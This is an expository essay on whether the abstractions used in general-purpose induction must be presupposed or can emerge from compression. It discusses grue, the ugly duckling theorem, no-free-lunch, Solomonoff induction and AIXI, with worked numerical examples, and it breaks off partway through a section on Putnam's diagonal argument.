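# Must the abstractions used in general-purpose induction be built in, or can they emerge from compressing experience?

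## What does it mean for an abstraction to be presupposed, or to emerge?

An abstraction is a concept or variable that keeps some distinctions in the data and drops others, so that one description covers many cases. "Ball", for example, covers red balls and blue ones, near and far, rolling and still. Anything that generalises from experience relies on abstractions, and people have disagreed for centuries about where the most general ones ("object", "position", "cause") come from. Some hold that a designer, or evolution, has to supply them before learning starts. Others hold that a learner can arrive at them unaided, by looking for short descriptions of what it has seen and done.

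Philosophers debated this question long before engineers did. Locke traced all ideas to experience, while Leibniz thought some were innate. Hume then pointed out that experience alone cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past, and Kant answered that space, time and cause are part of the form our experience must take.

### A robot and a rolling ball

Suppose a robot with a camera and a few motors is in a room where a ball rolls across the floor. Many times a second, its computer receives a long list of numbers from the camera and sends a short list to the motors. None of the numbers are labeled. Laflaquière (2016), in *Autonomous Grounding of Visual Field Experience through Sensorimotor Prediction*, likened the input of such a robot to static snow on a screen, and added that the numbers need not even encode an image. The robot has to predict where the ball will be next, and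 the question is whether someone has to give it the abstractions "ball" and "position" to do so.

Many engineers build abstractions in. A robotics tutorial, *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), describes models that represent the world in terms of object poses, velocities, contact states, masses and friction coefficients. Engineers typically reconstruct the scene in 3D, replay the robot's real movements in a simulator, and adjust the simulator until its results match what happened in reality. The machine is given from the start that there are objects and that objects have masses, and it only has to fit a few quantities, such as how heavy a ball is.

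Other systems leave all of that out. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network only on video frames and the accompanying actions, without labels or rewards. In one of their test worlds, an agent pushes a block around a flat surface. After training, the researchers fitted simple linear formulas, called probes, to predict physical quantities from the network's internal numbers. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.97 for the agent's location, 0.99 for the block's location and 0.90 for the block's angle. Objects can also emerge from raw video. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026) presents a model that generates several possible futures for a scene, and extracts objects by finding regions that move together across those futures.

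This seems to support emergence, but how strongly depends on what the network started with and on what we mean by a concept emerging.

### The basic terms

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes the life of a learning agent as a loop of two steps. First, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how desirable the current situation is. Then it learns from them and acts. The full, ordered record of this loop is the agent's interaction history. For the robot, it would be a camera frame, a reward, a motor command, the next camera frame, and so on.

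An abstraction can shrink such a history drastically. In Abel's example, a hiker heading back to a tent can ignore the weather and navigate with a mental map of six states, including the bridge and the camp. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. A low-resolution colour video of a swinging pendulum contains 49,152 numbers per frame, but the pendulum's angle and angular velocity describe its state completely.

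Induction means drawing conclusions that go beyond what has been observed. For example, a robot that has seen a ball bounce off a wall forty times uses induction when it expects the ball to bounce the next time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that any inductive problem can be framed as predicting how a sequence continues, which is why so much of the theory is about sequences.

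Past observations alone never determine what comes next. After 2, 4, 8, doubling gives 16, but the formula n² − n + 2 fits the same three numbers and gives 14. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these over the other is its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins trace the usual definition of the term to Tom Mitchell in 1980. Every learner has some inductive bias. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that a learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

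So every learner has some bias, and people who believe abstractions can emerge shouldn't claim otherwise. The question is whether that bias has to contain the concepts. A preference for short descriptions is a bias, but it is much less obvious that it contains the concept "ball". We call an abstraction presupposed if it is present in the learner before any data arrive, whether an engineer or evolution put it there. We call it emergent if the learner's starting vocabulary lacks it and the learning process forms it in response to data.

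### Why good prediction and short codes are the same thing

Suppose a learner gives an event a probability of 1/8. Three binary digits can distinguish eight equally likely events, so recording this one takes 3 bits. In general, the code length of data under a probability model p is −log₂ p(data) bits, so an event with probability 1 takes no bits and a very improbable one takes many.

Now let the ball be in one of eight floor squares in each frame. A learner with no idea where it will go next gives each square a probability of 1/8 and uses 3 bits per frame, or 300 bits for a hundred frames. Another learner has learned that the ball moves steadily. It gives the right square a probability of 7/8 and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven. It needs about 0.19 bits when it is right and 5.8 bits when it is wrong, so a hundred frames with one mistake take about 25 bits. Its better predictions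 also let it compress better, which means it exploits a regularity to record the data in fewer bits than their raw form takes.

The match is exact. Sterkenburg sets out the short derivation. Score a predictor at each step by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and add up the scores. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the product of the step-by-step probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence:

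Σ −log₂ p(next item | items so far) = −log₂ p(whole sequence).

The left side is the total prediction loss and the right side is a code length. Conversely, we can treat a code that uses L bits for an outcome as giving that outcome a probability of 2 to the power −L. Ranking predictors by this loss gives the same order as ranking the corresponding codes by length.

*Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) connects compression to concepts using a drawing of a house, a triangle on top of a square, on a grid of 128 by 128 black or white pixels. Listing every pixel takes 16,384 bits. If nearly everything is white, it takes fewer bits to list only the black points, at 14 bits each, and Franz calls this step the discovery of the concept POINT. If the points fall on straight lines, it takes even fewer bits to list only the ends of the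 lines, and the learner then has the concept LINE. The house has six lines with two ends each, so the whole drawing takes 169 bits.

The calculation makes the result look slightly better than it is. It omits the bits needed to state the rule that turns two end points into a line. It also uses a code that represents each point as a pair of coordinates, so something very like "position" was in the code before POINT or LINE appeared.

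To stop people from choosing a convenient code after the fact, theorists measure descriptions as programs for a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other computer when it gets the right program (a laptop running an emulator of an old games console is doing this on a small scale). The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes such a machine, U, print x:

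K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print, with a thousand random digits, whose shortest program has to contain the digits themselves. Program lengths depend on the choice of machine U, called the reference machine. No general method computes K, the length of the shortest program, so real learners can only approximate it. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor, builds on the same idea by weighing all programs consistent with the data and favouring the short ones.

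The shortest description need not be the best predictor, though. In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li (2008) imagine a coin that lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, where the evidence so far gives the first hypothesis a probability of 2/3. That hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 1/3, but the best prediction averages over both hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and puts it at 4/9. Vitányi and Li still conclude that compression almost always gives optimal prediction. But if a learner spreads its belief over many hypotheses, there may be no single description in which we can look for its concepts.

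### Five places where a designer's choices enter

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, went back to the released LeWorldModel networks and probed them for velocity as well as position. Position came out very well, with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect reading. Velocity came out at or below chance in all four test worlds. The reason is almost embarrassingly simple. Training rewards the network for predicting its own encoding of the next single frame, and a still picture of a ball rolling left is identical to a still picture of the same ball, in the same spot, rolling right. The encoding of one frame therefore cannot carry velocity, however big the network or long the training. (Several frames in a row do contain it in principle. That linear probes failed there too is a fact about these networks, and the proof does not cover it.)

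The choice of training target left the network without a concept of velocity, though nobody intended this. Asking whether a concept was "built in" therefore requires asking where it could have been built in, and there are at least five places to look.

1. Sensors and actions: what the learner can register and what it can do. A camera hands over brightness values in a fixed grid, and a robot without motors can never try pushing the ball.
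2. The description language: the stock of expressions in which the learner can frame a hypothesis. It may be a programming language, a network architecture, or a ready-made list of poses and masses.
3. The prior weights: how strongly the learner favours some of those expressions before it has data. Two learners with the same language can disagree about what follows 2, 4, 8.
4. The goal or reward, which here includes any training objective. A learner that has to predict every pixel pays for errors about the carpet as well as the ball. One that has to catch the ball can forget the carpet.
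5. The limit on computation. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the relevant bound: a universal solver needs at most 2 to the power ℓ times as long as the best special-purpose solver, where ℓ is the length of that solver's program in bits. For a program of only 100 bits the factor is about 10³⁰. Experience can bring it down, because a learner that reuses parts of old solutions can write new ones in fewer bits.

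An abstraction can be presupposed at one of these places but not at another. For example, LeWorldModel's description language had no variable for position, but its camera images were already laid out in space.

A simulation by Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018), in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, shows how hard it can be to decide whether an abstraction was presupposed or emerged. Their agent viewed a grid of 20 by 20 pixels through a 3 by 3 window, which it moved at random, and had no information about what its inputs or movements meant. Two patches in the grid kept their internal pattern while they moved around. Their pixel values came from the same distribution as the background, so the agent could not identify them from a single view. After 30 million steps, the researchers' method sorted the agent's sensory states into one group for each patch and one for the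 rest, giving the three groups they had hoped for.

That agent's starting vocabulary did not include "object". But the researchers had decided to store its experience as a network of 250 sensory states joined by movements, and then to cut the network into tightly connected groups. A thing whose parts reliably predict one another is close to a definition of an object. The concept emerged if we judge by the description language alone, but a good part of it was arguably already present in the preference for tight groups, which works like a prior weight.

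### Three strengths of the emergence claim

People who say that a concept can emerge may mean quite different things, and they often treat evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

In the weakest sense, an abstraction is presupposed if the learner's starting language can express it. This condition is easy to meet: some program computes the position of a ball from pixels, so any universal programming language can express "position". Franz objects that when a designer lays out the whole space of hypotheses in advance, learning becomes mere selection from it. This objection has some merit, but making a concept expressible is different from discovering it, just as inventing the alphabet is different from writing the novels it can spell.

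A stronger claim is that the learner will in fact form the concept, with the data and computing time it has. A learner that can express a concept may still fail to form it. Chen and colleagues trained networks to predict video of physical systems through a narrow internal code. When they shrank the code directly to the number of variables the system needed, the predictions broke down, even though a code that short could describe the system. To find it, they had to train a first network with a larger code, estimate the number of variables from that code, and then train a second network to compress it further.

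An abstraction that emerges may also look little like the textbook concept. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used clips of a rolling ball to probe large networks that learn from video. They could read both the ball's speed and its direction inside the networks, but direction was spread over tens of dimensions, and changing it meant adjusting dozens of them together. The networks therefore have the variable "direction" if that only requires the information to be present, but this study is evidence against their having it if the variable must be a compact, reusable quantity.

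The strongest claim is that the concept will mean something to the learner. A probe cannot establish this, because the experimenter who fits it already knows what position is and supplies the true values. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding argument concerns what makes a symbol be about a ball for the system that uses it, without an outsider to interpret it. Even a probe that read off the ball's position without error would not answer that question.

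## Can a learner generalise without being told which similarities count?

To mean anything to a learner, a concept has to group things so that what happened with some of them can guide expectations about others. But any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, and a record of past observations has no labels marking which respects matter. Three classic arguments conclude from this that a learner can never begin to generalise from experience alone.

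### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best known of these arguments in 1955, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Pick a future date, say the start of 2030. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. (No emerald has to change colour to be grue. The date concerns when people look.)

Every emerald examined so far is green. Since they were all examined before 2030, they are also all grue. The record therefore contains as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green", and no exceptions to either. But an emerald first dug up in 2031 should be blue if the first hypothesis is true and green if the second is. If a hypothesis gains support simply from its instances, the two have equal support, and examining another million emeralds before 2030 won't change that.

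Which predicates look time-bound depends on which ones you start from. "Grue" looks gerrymandered to us because its definition contains a date and "green" needs none. Goodman responded by adding a second word, "bleen", which applies to a thing if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

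Green and grue still differ in a way that doesn't depend on definitions. A camera can detect green without a clock, but a device needs the date to keep detecting grue after 2030. That is a decent reason to treat "green" as the simpler predicate, but it depends on the sensor, which the learner had before it saw any emeralds.

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched and is the predicate to project onto new cases. This describes our habits well enough, but it doesn't help a learner that has no habits yet. Past success doesn't favour "green" either, because anyone who had been predicting with "grue" all along would have been right exactly as often.

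### Counting shared properties

The physicist Satosi Watanabe reached a similar conclusion in the 1960s by counting. The features "white" and "feathered" are enough to distinguish four objects: a white swan, a grey cygnet (the "ugly duckling" of Andersen's story), a white teapot and a grey teapot. The swan shares one of these features with the cygnet and none with the grey teapot, which seems right.

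We can build further predicates by combining those two features with "and", "or" and "not". If we treat predicates that are true of the same objects as the same predicate, then a predicate is just a subset of the objects. Four objects have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 subsets, since each object is either in or out, and our two features can express all of them.

Now count the predicates that are true of both the swan and the cygnet. Both have to be in, and each teapot can be in or out, so there are 2 × 2 = 4:

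- "feathered"
- "feathered or white"
- "feathered or not white"
- "white or not white", which is true of everything.

For the swan and the grey teapot there are also four:

- "white if and only if feathered"
- "white or not feathered"
- "feathered or not white"
- "white or not white".

With n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. This ratio is 1/3 for any two distinguishable things in a finite world. Watanabe called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

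"White if and only if feathered" looks contrived when we start from "white" and "feathered". But if we call that property "matched" and start from "white" and "matched", then "feathered" becomes "white if and only if matched", and "feathered" is the one that looks contrived. Goodman used the same trick with grue, and Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

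Some philosophers respond that not every predicate stands for a genuine property. Blumson shows that it is hard to prune the list on logical grounds. Banning negative properties requires knowing which ones are negative, but "foreign" and "local" are each the negation of the other. If we drop only the predicates that nothing satisfies, any two things still share as many predicates as before. If we keep only the most specific predicates, such as "white and feathered", no two of our objects share any, so all pairs are equally dissimilar. Blumson prefers to keep the properties and give the more natural or important ones greater weight.

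Weighting the predicates breaks the tie. For example, let a predicate count for 1 if it is true of everything, and otherwise for ½ if it takes one feature word to express and ¼ if it takes two. The predicates shared by the swan and the cygnet then add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 2, and those shared by the swan and the grey teapot add up to 1 + ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 1.75. But if we start from "white" and "matched" instead, the two totals swap.

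*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) applies the same idea to programs on a universal computer. Each program picks out a set of objects, and its weight falls exponentially with its length. If the weight falls very steeply, only the shortest programs matter, and the dissimilarity of two objects reduces to the number of bits needed to describe one given the other. If all programs count equally, every pair of objects is equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem.

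### Where could the weights come from?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that we are born with a sense of which things are more alike than others. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls this sense of comparative similarity one of our animal endowments. He takes it to be a product of natural selection insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for our simple predictions to succeed.

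This is a plausible account of why people sort by green, but selection faces the same difficulty as the learner. An animal that sorted by grue would so far have eaten the same berries as one that sorts by green, and left as many offspring. But selection can act on the resources a brain needs. A brain that sorts by grue needs some way to keep track of the date, and before 2030 the extra machinery brings no benefit. So evolution could favour green for much the same reason as an engineer would, because it takes fewer resources to build.

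A sense of similarity that evolution supplied is built in, however useful it may be, though how much of one human infants have is an empirical question. But Quine held that our standards of similarity change as we grow up, and that science eventually replaces them with standards that come from its theories. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo.

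Experience can therefore adjust the weights, and *Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) examines when it can determine them. The learner in the paper predicts from similar past cases and uses the same cases to learn how much each attribute should count towards similarity. There is a single best set of weights when there are many observations and few relevant variables, but usually not when there are many variables relative to the observations. In that case, finding a best set is also computationally hard. A robot with a camera starts out with this problem, since it has very few frames and each contains tens of thousands of numbers. However many observations a learner has, they can't show how to weight two attributes that have always occurred together, as green and grue have.

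### A learner with no bias at all

Tom Mitchell's 1980 argument is the most direct of the three, because he considers what would happen if we removed all bias from a learner. Suppose a robot can distinguish eight kinds of object, each red or blue, large or small, and a ball or a box. It has to learn which kinds roll when pushed. A hypothesis specifies whether each kind rolls, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. An unbiased robot starts with all of them and rules one out only when an observation contradicts it.

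The robot pushes five kinds of object. The large red ball, the small red ball and the large blue ball roll. The large red box and the small blue box don't. This leaves 2³ = 8 hypotheses that agree with all five results and differ on the three kinds the robot hasn't pushed.

Anyone would predict that the small blue ball will roll, since every ball so far has rolled. But for each remaining hypothesis on which it rolls, there is another that is identical except that it doesn't, so the hypotheses split four to four. They split the same way on each of the other two untested kinds. If the robot pushes a sixth kind, four hypotheses remain, and they split two to two on each of the last two. A single hypothesis remains only when the robot has pushed all eight kinds, and by then it has nothing left to predict. An unbiased learner can therefore only memorise.

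### The no-free-lunch theorems

Mitchell's count leads to the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. Cullen Schaffer proved an early version in 1994, and David Wolpert published general versions two years later. The proof is short for the robot's case. Whatever rule the robot uses, it makes one guess about each of the three kinds it hasn't pushed. Each guess is right on four of the eight remaining hypotheses, so the average score is 1.5 out of 3 whether the robot uses the rule "balls roll", its exact opposite, or a coin toss.

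The simple version of the theorem depends on four assumptions:

1. All possible assignments of labels to instances count equally in the average.
2. Only unseen instances count towards the score. Otherwise a learner that remembers what it saw would beat one that forgets.
3. The score is the number of errors, and all errors are equally bad.
4. The labels don't influence which instances the learner gets to see. If a teacher always shows things that roll first, then an object's absence from the early examples is evidence that it doesn't roll.

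The third assumption matters because the learners no longer tie if we score the robot by code length instead. A robot that always gives a probability of 1/2 uses 1 bit per prediction. One that is 90 percent confident uses 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, which averages 1.74 bits if it is right half the time. The best learner is therefore the one that always gives 1/2 and never learns anything. Sterkenburg notes that precise no-free-lunch results always need a specified learning problem and notion of success, and that some sufficiently weak specifications do allow a free lunch.

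The first assumption is the most contentious. It treats each unseen label as the toss of a fair coin, which is less neutral than it sounds. Of all strings of a thousand labels, fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits, because there are too few short programs to generate more of them. A learner that gives every string equal weight therefore assigns almost no probability, before seeing any data, to the labels having a pattern worth finding.

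Rathmanner and Hutter call this assumption misguided, and absurd when applied to the real world. It implies that even if every raven we have ever seen was black, the next one is just as likely to be white or red. They propose favouring simple hypotheses and assuming that the world has some structure, without specifying what that structure is. Given those assumptions, one can prove that learning works.

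This is a good reply to the theorem, since nobody has to accept a uniform average over all possible worlds. It doesn't fully answer Hume, because our reason for expecting structure is that we have found it so far. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge the same circularity in Mitchell's assumption that a hypothesis which fits enough training examples will also fit unseen cases. The assumption also can't hold for both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which fit every example we have but make incompatible predictions about 2031.

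### Does the bias have to contain the concepts?

The three arguments establish that a learner needs some inductive bias. People often draw the stronger conclusion that somebody has to supply the right concepts in advance. The robot is a good test case for that conclusion.

A modest bias would limit the robot to rules that use a single feature, like "red things roll" or "small things don't". The only such rule that fits the five pushes is "round things roll", so the robot predicts that the small blue ball will roll. It does this without being told that shape matters more than colour, though it was given the feature "round".

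A second robot has the same bias but different features. It has "red", but instead of "round" and "large" it has "rarge", which is true of red things that are round and blue things that are large, and "lound", which is true of red things that are large and blue things that are round. It can tell all eight kinds apart as well as the first robot can.

| Object | Did it roll? | Round? | Rarge? |
|---|---|---|---|
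| Large red ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Small red ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Large blue ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Large red box | no | no | no |
| Small blue box | no | no | no |
| Small blue ball | not pushed | yes | no |
| Large blue box | not pushed | no | yes |
| Small red box | not pushed | no | no |

The only single-feature rule that fits this robot's observations is "rarge things roll". It therefore expects the small blue ball to stay put and the large blue box to roll. The two robots had the same preference and the same data, but they disagree because their vocabularies differ. This is evidence for the presupposition side. A preference for simple rules needs a language to state them in, and which rules are simple depends on that language. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that even an arbitrarily complex string can have a very short description in a language made for the purpose.

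However, the second robot isn't stuck with its mistake. Suppose it merely prefers short rules instead of refusing to consider long ones, and then pushes the small blue ball, which rolls, and the large blue box, which doesn't. The shortest rule that still fits, using "and", "or" and "not", is that things roll if they are red and rarge or blue and lound. That is the concept "round" in other words, and it leads the robot to expect, correctly, that the small red box will stay put. The concept was missing from its list of features, and it formed the concept in response to data, at a cost of two wrong predictions. (With grue the cost could be higher, since no observation before 2030 can reveal the mistake.)

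A starting vocabulary can also favour "round" over "rarge" without containing either. If both robots have to build their features out of pixels, using ordinary arithmetic, a program that recognises rarge things has to check the colour, then the shape of the red things and the size of the blue ones. Since it contains a test for roundness, we should expect it to be longer than a program that only recognises round things. To make "rarge" the shorter of the two, a designer would have to choose a language that favours it, and how freely they can choose depends on which reference machines we allow.

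Titelbaum would not accept that this solves the problem. In *Not Enough There There*, he argues that language dependence affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because the evidence itself doesn't contain enough information to favour one conclusion over another. He thinks dividing properties into natural and unnatural ones doesn't help. One could likewise ask why pixels and arithmetic should be the privileged starting point.

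This objection seems right about what justifies the robot's expectations. Sterkenburg describes a common view among Bayesians that inductive assumptions have no absolute justification, and nothing in the robot's arithmetic provides one. But the robot can make predictions without a justification. It does need some sensors, some language and some preference among hypotheses, which any robot an engineer builds will have, but none of the three arguments shows that "round" has to be built into any of these.

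## How does Solomonoff induction learn when it is given no concepts?

Any learner needs a language for its hypotheses and a preference among them. In the early 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a language and a preference that don't mention objects, positions or causes. The language is the set of all programs for a universal computer, and the preference is for short ones. To predict the next bit of a sequence, his method goes through four steps:

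1. Take every program for the reference machine, which reads a program bit by bit and prints bits that it can't take back.
2. Give a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Cross out every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
4. Give each possible next bit a probability equal to its share of the remaining weight.

Some of these programs compute where a ball will be, and most are junk. Nobody marks which are which.

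### Four programs and a surprise

Suppose our robot records a 1 in each frame in which the ball touches a wall and a 0 in every other frame. A real robot would have to work from pixels, but a single bit keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that only four programs exist, with lengths of 2, 4, 6 and 7 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/128, or 32, 8, 2 and 1 parts out of 43.

| Output of the program | Length | Share before any data | Share after 000 | Share after 0001 |
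|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000… (the ball never touches a wall) | 2 bits | 74% | 91% | 0 |
| 01010101… (it touches one every second frame) | 4 bits | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| 00010001… (every fourth frame) | 6 bits | 5% | 6% | 67% |
| 00011111… (it rolls up to the wall and stays) | 7 bits | 2% | 3% | 33% |

After three 0s, the robot assigns a probability of 32/35, or 91 percent, to a fourth 0. Then the ball hits the wall and the robot receives a 1. This eliminates the most probable program, and the two programs that had 9 percent between them now share all the probability. The robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to the next digit being 0. If it is, only the correct program remains.

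The robot learned all this by eliminating hypotheses. The two that remained kept their original weights, but their shares of the total weight grew because the others were gone. Unequal weights break the ties that kept Mitchell's unbiased robot from learning. Franz's complaint that learning from a fixed space of hypotheses is mere selection applies here, though the space contains everything that a program can compute.

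### Where the weights come from

The real method uses infinitely many programs. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains the weights with coin tosses. If we feed random tosses to the machine as its program, the chance that they spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that the machine's output starts with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−length(p), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x.

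The sum counts each program only up to the last bit the machine needs to print x. The probability that a 1 follows x is ξ(x1) / ξ(x). The method also covers random data, since a long enough program can contain them.

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives the same method from four requirements on a learner's behaviour. The learner must state its guess as a program, be consistent about which bets it accepts, base its initial choice between programs only on their length and the stakes, and keep any program that still fits the data.

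The third demand depends on how we encode things, though it sounds neutral. In their own example, a closed box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates vegetables from fruit and the second separates apples from oranges, then treating both values of each bit as equally likely gives the carrot a probability of 1/2. If each item has its own letter and the letters are equally likely, the carrot gets 1/3. For programs, the reference machine serves as the code.

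### Why it works

The method's guarantees follow from one inequality. Let ν be any rival predictor that a program can compute, and let K(ν) be the length of the shortest such program. Then, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine, every string x satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x).

Theorists call this property dominance. It holds because the mixture includes the rival, which contributes 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) to the sum, and the other terms can't be negative.

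Even a fraction as small as 2^−100 is fixed before any data arrive. If we take logarithms, the inequality means that the mixture needs at most K(ν) bits more than the rival to record the data, however long the data get. In the toy example, the program for 00010001… started with 2/43 of the weight, and −log₂(2/43) is 4.4 bits. If that program is right, the robot needs 0.3 bits for the second frame, 3.5 for the surprise in the fourth and 0.6 for the fifth. These add up to 4.4 bits, and later frames add nothing. Sterkenburg proves that this limit on the extra code length holds for every sequence, including sequences that no program generates.

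Dominance also limits the prediction errors. Suppose the source is a program without any randomness, and let ξₜ be the probability that the learner gave to the bit that actually came at step t. For any number a between 0 and 1, (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. As with code lengths, the logarithms of all the ξₜ add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, and dominance keeps that probability at or above 2^−K. Therefore

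Σ (1 − ξₜ)² ≤ −½ Σ ln ξₜ = −½ ln ξ(whole sequence) ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K.

Solomonoff proved a version for random sources in 1978. If μ is the true source, the expected squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, are at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), apart from a constant that depends on the machine.

Each bit of complexity in the source thus adds at most about 0.35 to the total squared error. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so the learner can expect to make no more than about 34,700 predictions that bad in an infinite run. The bound doesn't limit when these errors happen, because a program in which the ball rolls back and forth for a century and then does something new takes only a few extra bits to write.

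Sterkenburg argues that the learner is reliable because of dominance rather than simplicity, and any mixture that gives some positive weight to every computable source has dominance. He is right about the long-run guarantee. But the weights can't add up to more than 1, so no learner can give every source a large weight, and one that favours short programs will make fewer errors when the source is simple.

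### What "the source is computable" assumes

The error bound requires that some program can compute the source's probabilities, but the source itself can be random. A fair coin meets this requirement, and a learner predicting its tosses will settle on a probability of 1/2 for heads. This holds even though almost no infinite sequence of tosses is the output of a program, since there are only countably many programs.

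Sterkenburg points out that anyone who calls Solomonoff induction universal has to hold that we can only ever encounter computably generated data, perhaps because nature itself is computable. This is still an assumption about the world, and he finds it hard to evaluate. On a more modest reading, the learner does about as well as any computable rival, whatever the source of the data.

Computability is a very weak inductive bias. It would hold in a world without objects, or even without space. The theorem therefore supports the emergence side by proving that a learner can come to predict the ball correctly without being told that balls exist. But the proof covers only the learner's predictions, not whether the surviving programs contain anything we would recognise as "ball".

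### From predicting to acting

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to agents. His agent, AIXI, uses programs that take its actions as input and print observations and rewards, so each program is a possible world. In step k of a life that lasts m steps, it chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−length(q).

The formula is easier to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would turn the actions a₁…aₘ into exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, which gives the plausibility of that history. The bracket is the reward the agent would still collect in that history. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the world might do and pick the best action at each later step. In effect, AIXI considers every possible future in every world that fits its past and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

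Hutter notes that no active agent can have a loss bound like the one for prediction. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one possible world, the left door leads to a room with rewards and the right door to an empty room. In another, the rooms are swapped. No first choice is right in both worlds, and learning afterwards doesn't help because the agent can't go back. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) therefore goes too far when it describes AIXI as an agent that will quickly learn an accurate model and then act optimally.

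An agent may also never find out that it is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a "dogmatic prior", a choice of weights that Leike and Hutter constructed in 2015. This prior makes AIXI believe strongly that it will never get reward again if it departs from an arbitrary routine, so AIXI sticks to the routine and never tests the belief. Hutter did prove that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and better in some. He concedes that some of the known optimality results are weaker than one would like.

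### Hutter's case for emergence

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour shouldn't have a simple description, "with most traits of intelligence being emergent". He compares it to fractals, where a one-line rule can produce endless detail, and to chemistry, whose variety follows from a compact physical theory. He presents AIXI as an answer to people who think intelligence is too messy for a formula.

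Planning and memory are built into AIXI's formula. The sums and maxima are a search through possible futures, and AIXI remembers its whole interaction history. Logic isn't built in, and Hutter says it would be very interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically because doing so brings reward. An AIXI controlling a humanoid robot would also have to learn vision, language and motor skills from scratch. Hutter adds that it would need a teacher at first, because otherwise it would run out of battery.

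His view of concepts follows from this. AIXI's models of its world are short programs that reproduce its history, and these programs are all the knowledge it has. "Any ontology is implicit in these programs", he writes, where an ontology is an inventory of the kinds of things that exist. On this view, the agent has the concept "ball" if the shortest programs that reproduce its history represent certain pixels as a ball, so nobody needs to build the concept in.

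This would be emergence in a strong sense, but most of it is conjecture. Hutter says nobody had yet explored how relational or hierarchical memory arises from compression. Relational memory would hold facts like "the ball is left of the box", and hierarchical memory would treat a wheel as part of a car. These are the kinds of structure that people on the presupposition side say a designer has to supply. Hutter also says that he had proved some of his claims about AIXI's traits, but that most remained to be addressed. The fractal and the chemistry show that simple rules can have rich consequences, which is a reason to look for concepts in short programs but not evidence that short programs contain them.

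### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable method of induction can eventually detect every computable pattern. He wanted a universal method to be computable and to detect all such patterns. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

The proof, in the short form that Sterkenburg gives, builds a sequence to defeat a given predictor. Each new bit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability of more than 1/2, so it never learns the sequence. But if the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, because a program can generate it by following this procedure.

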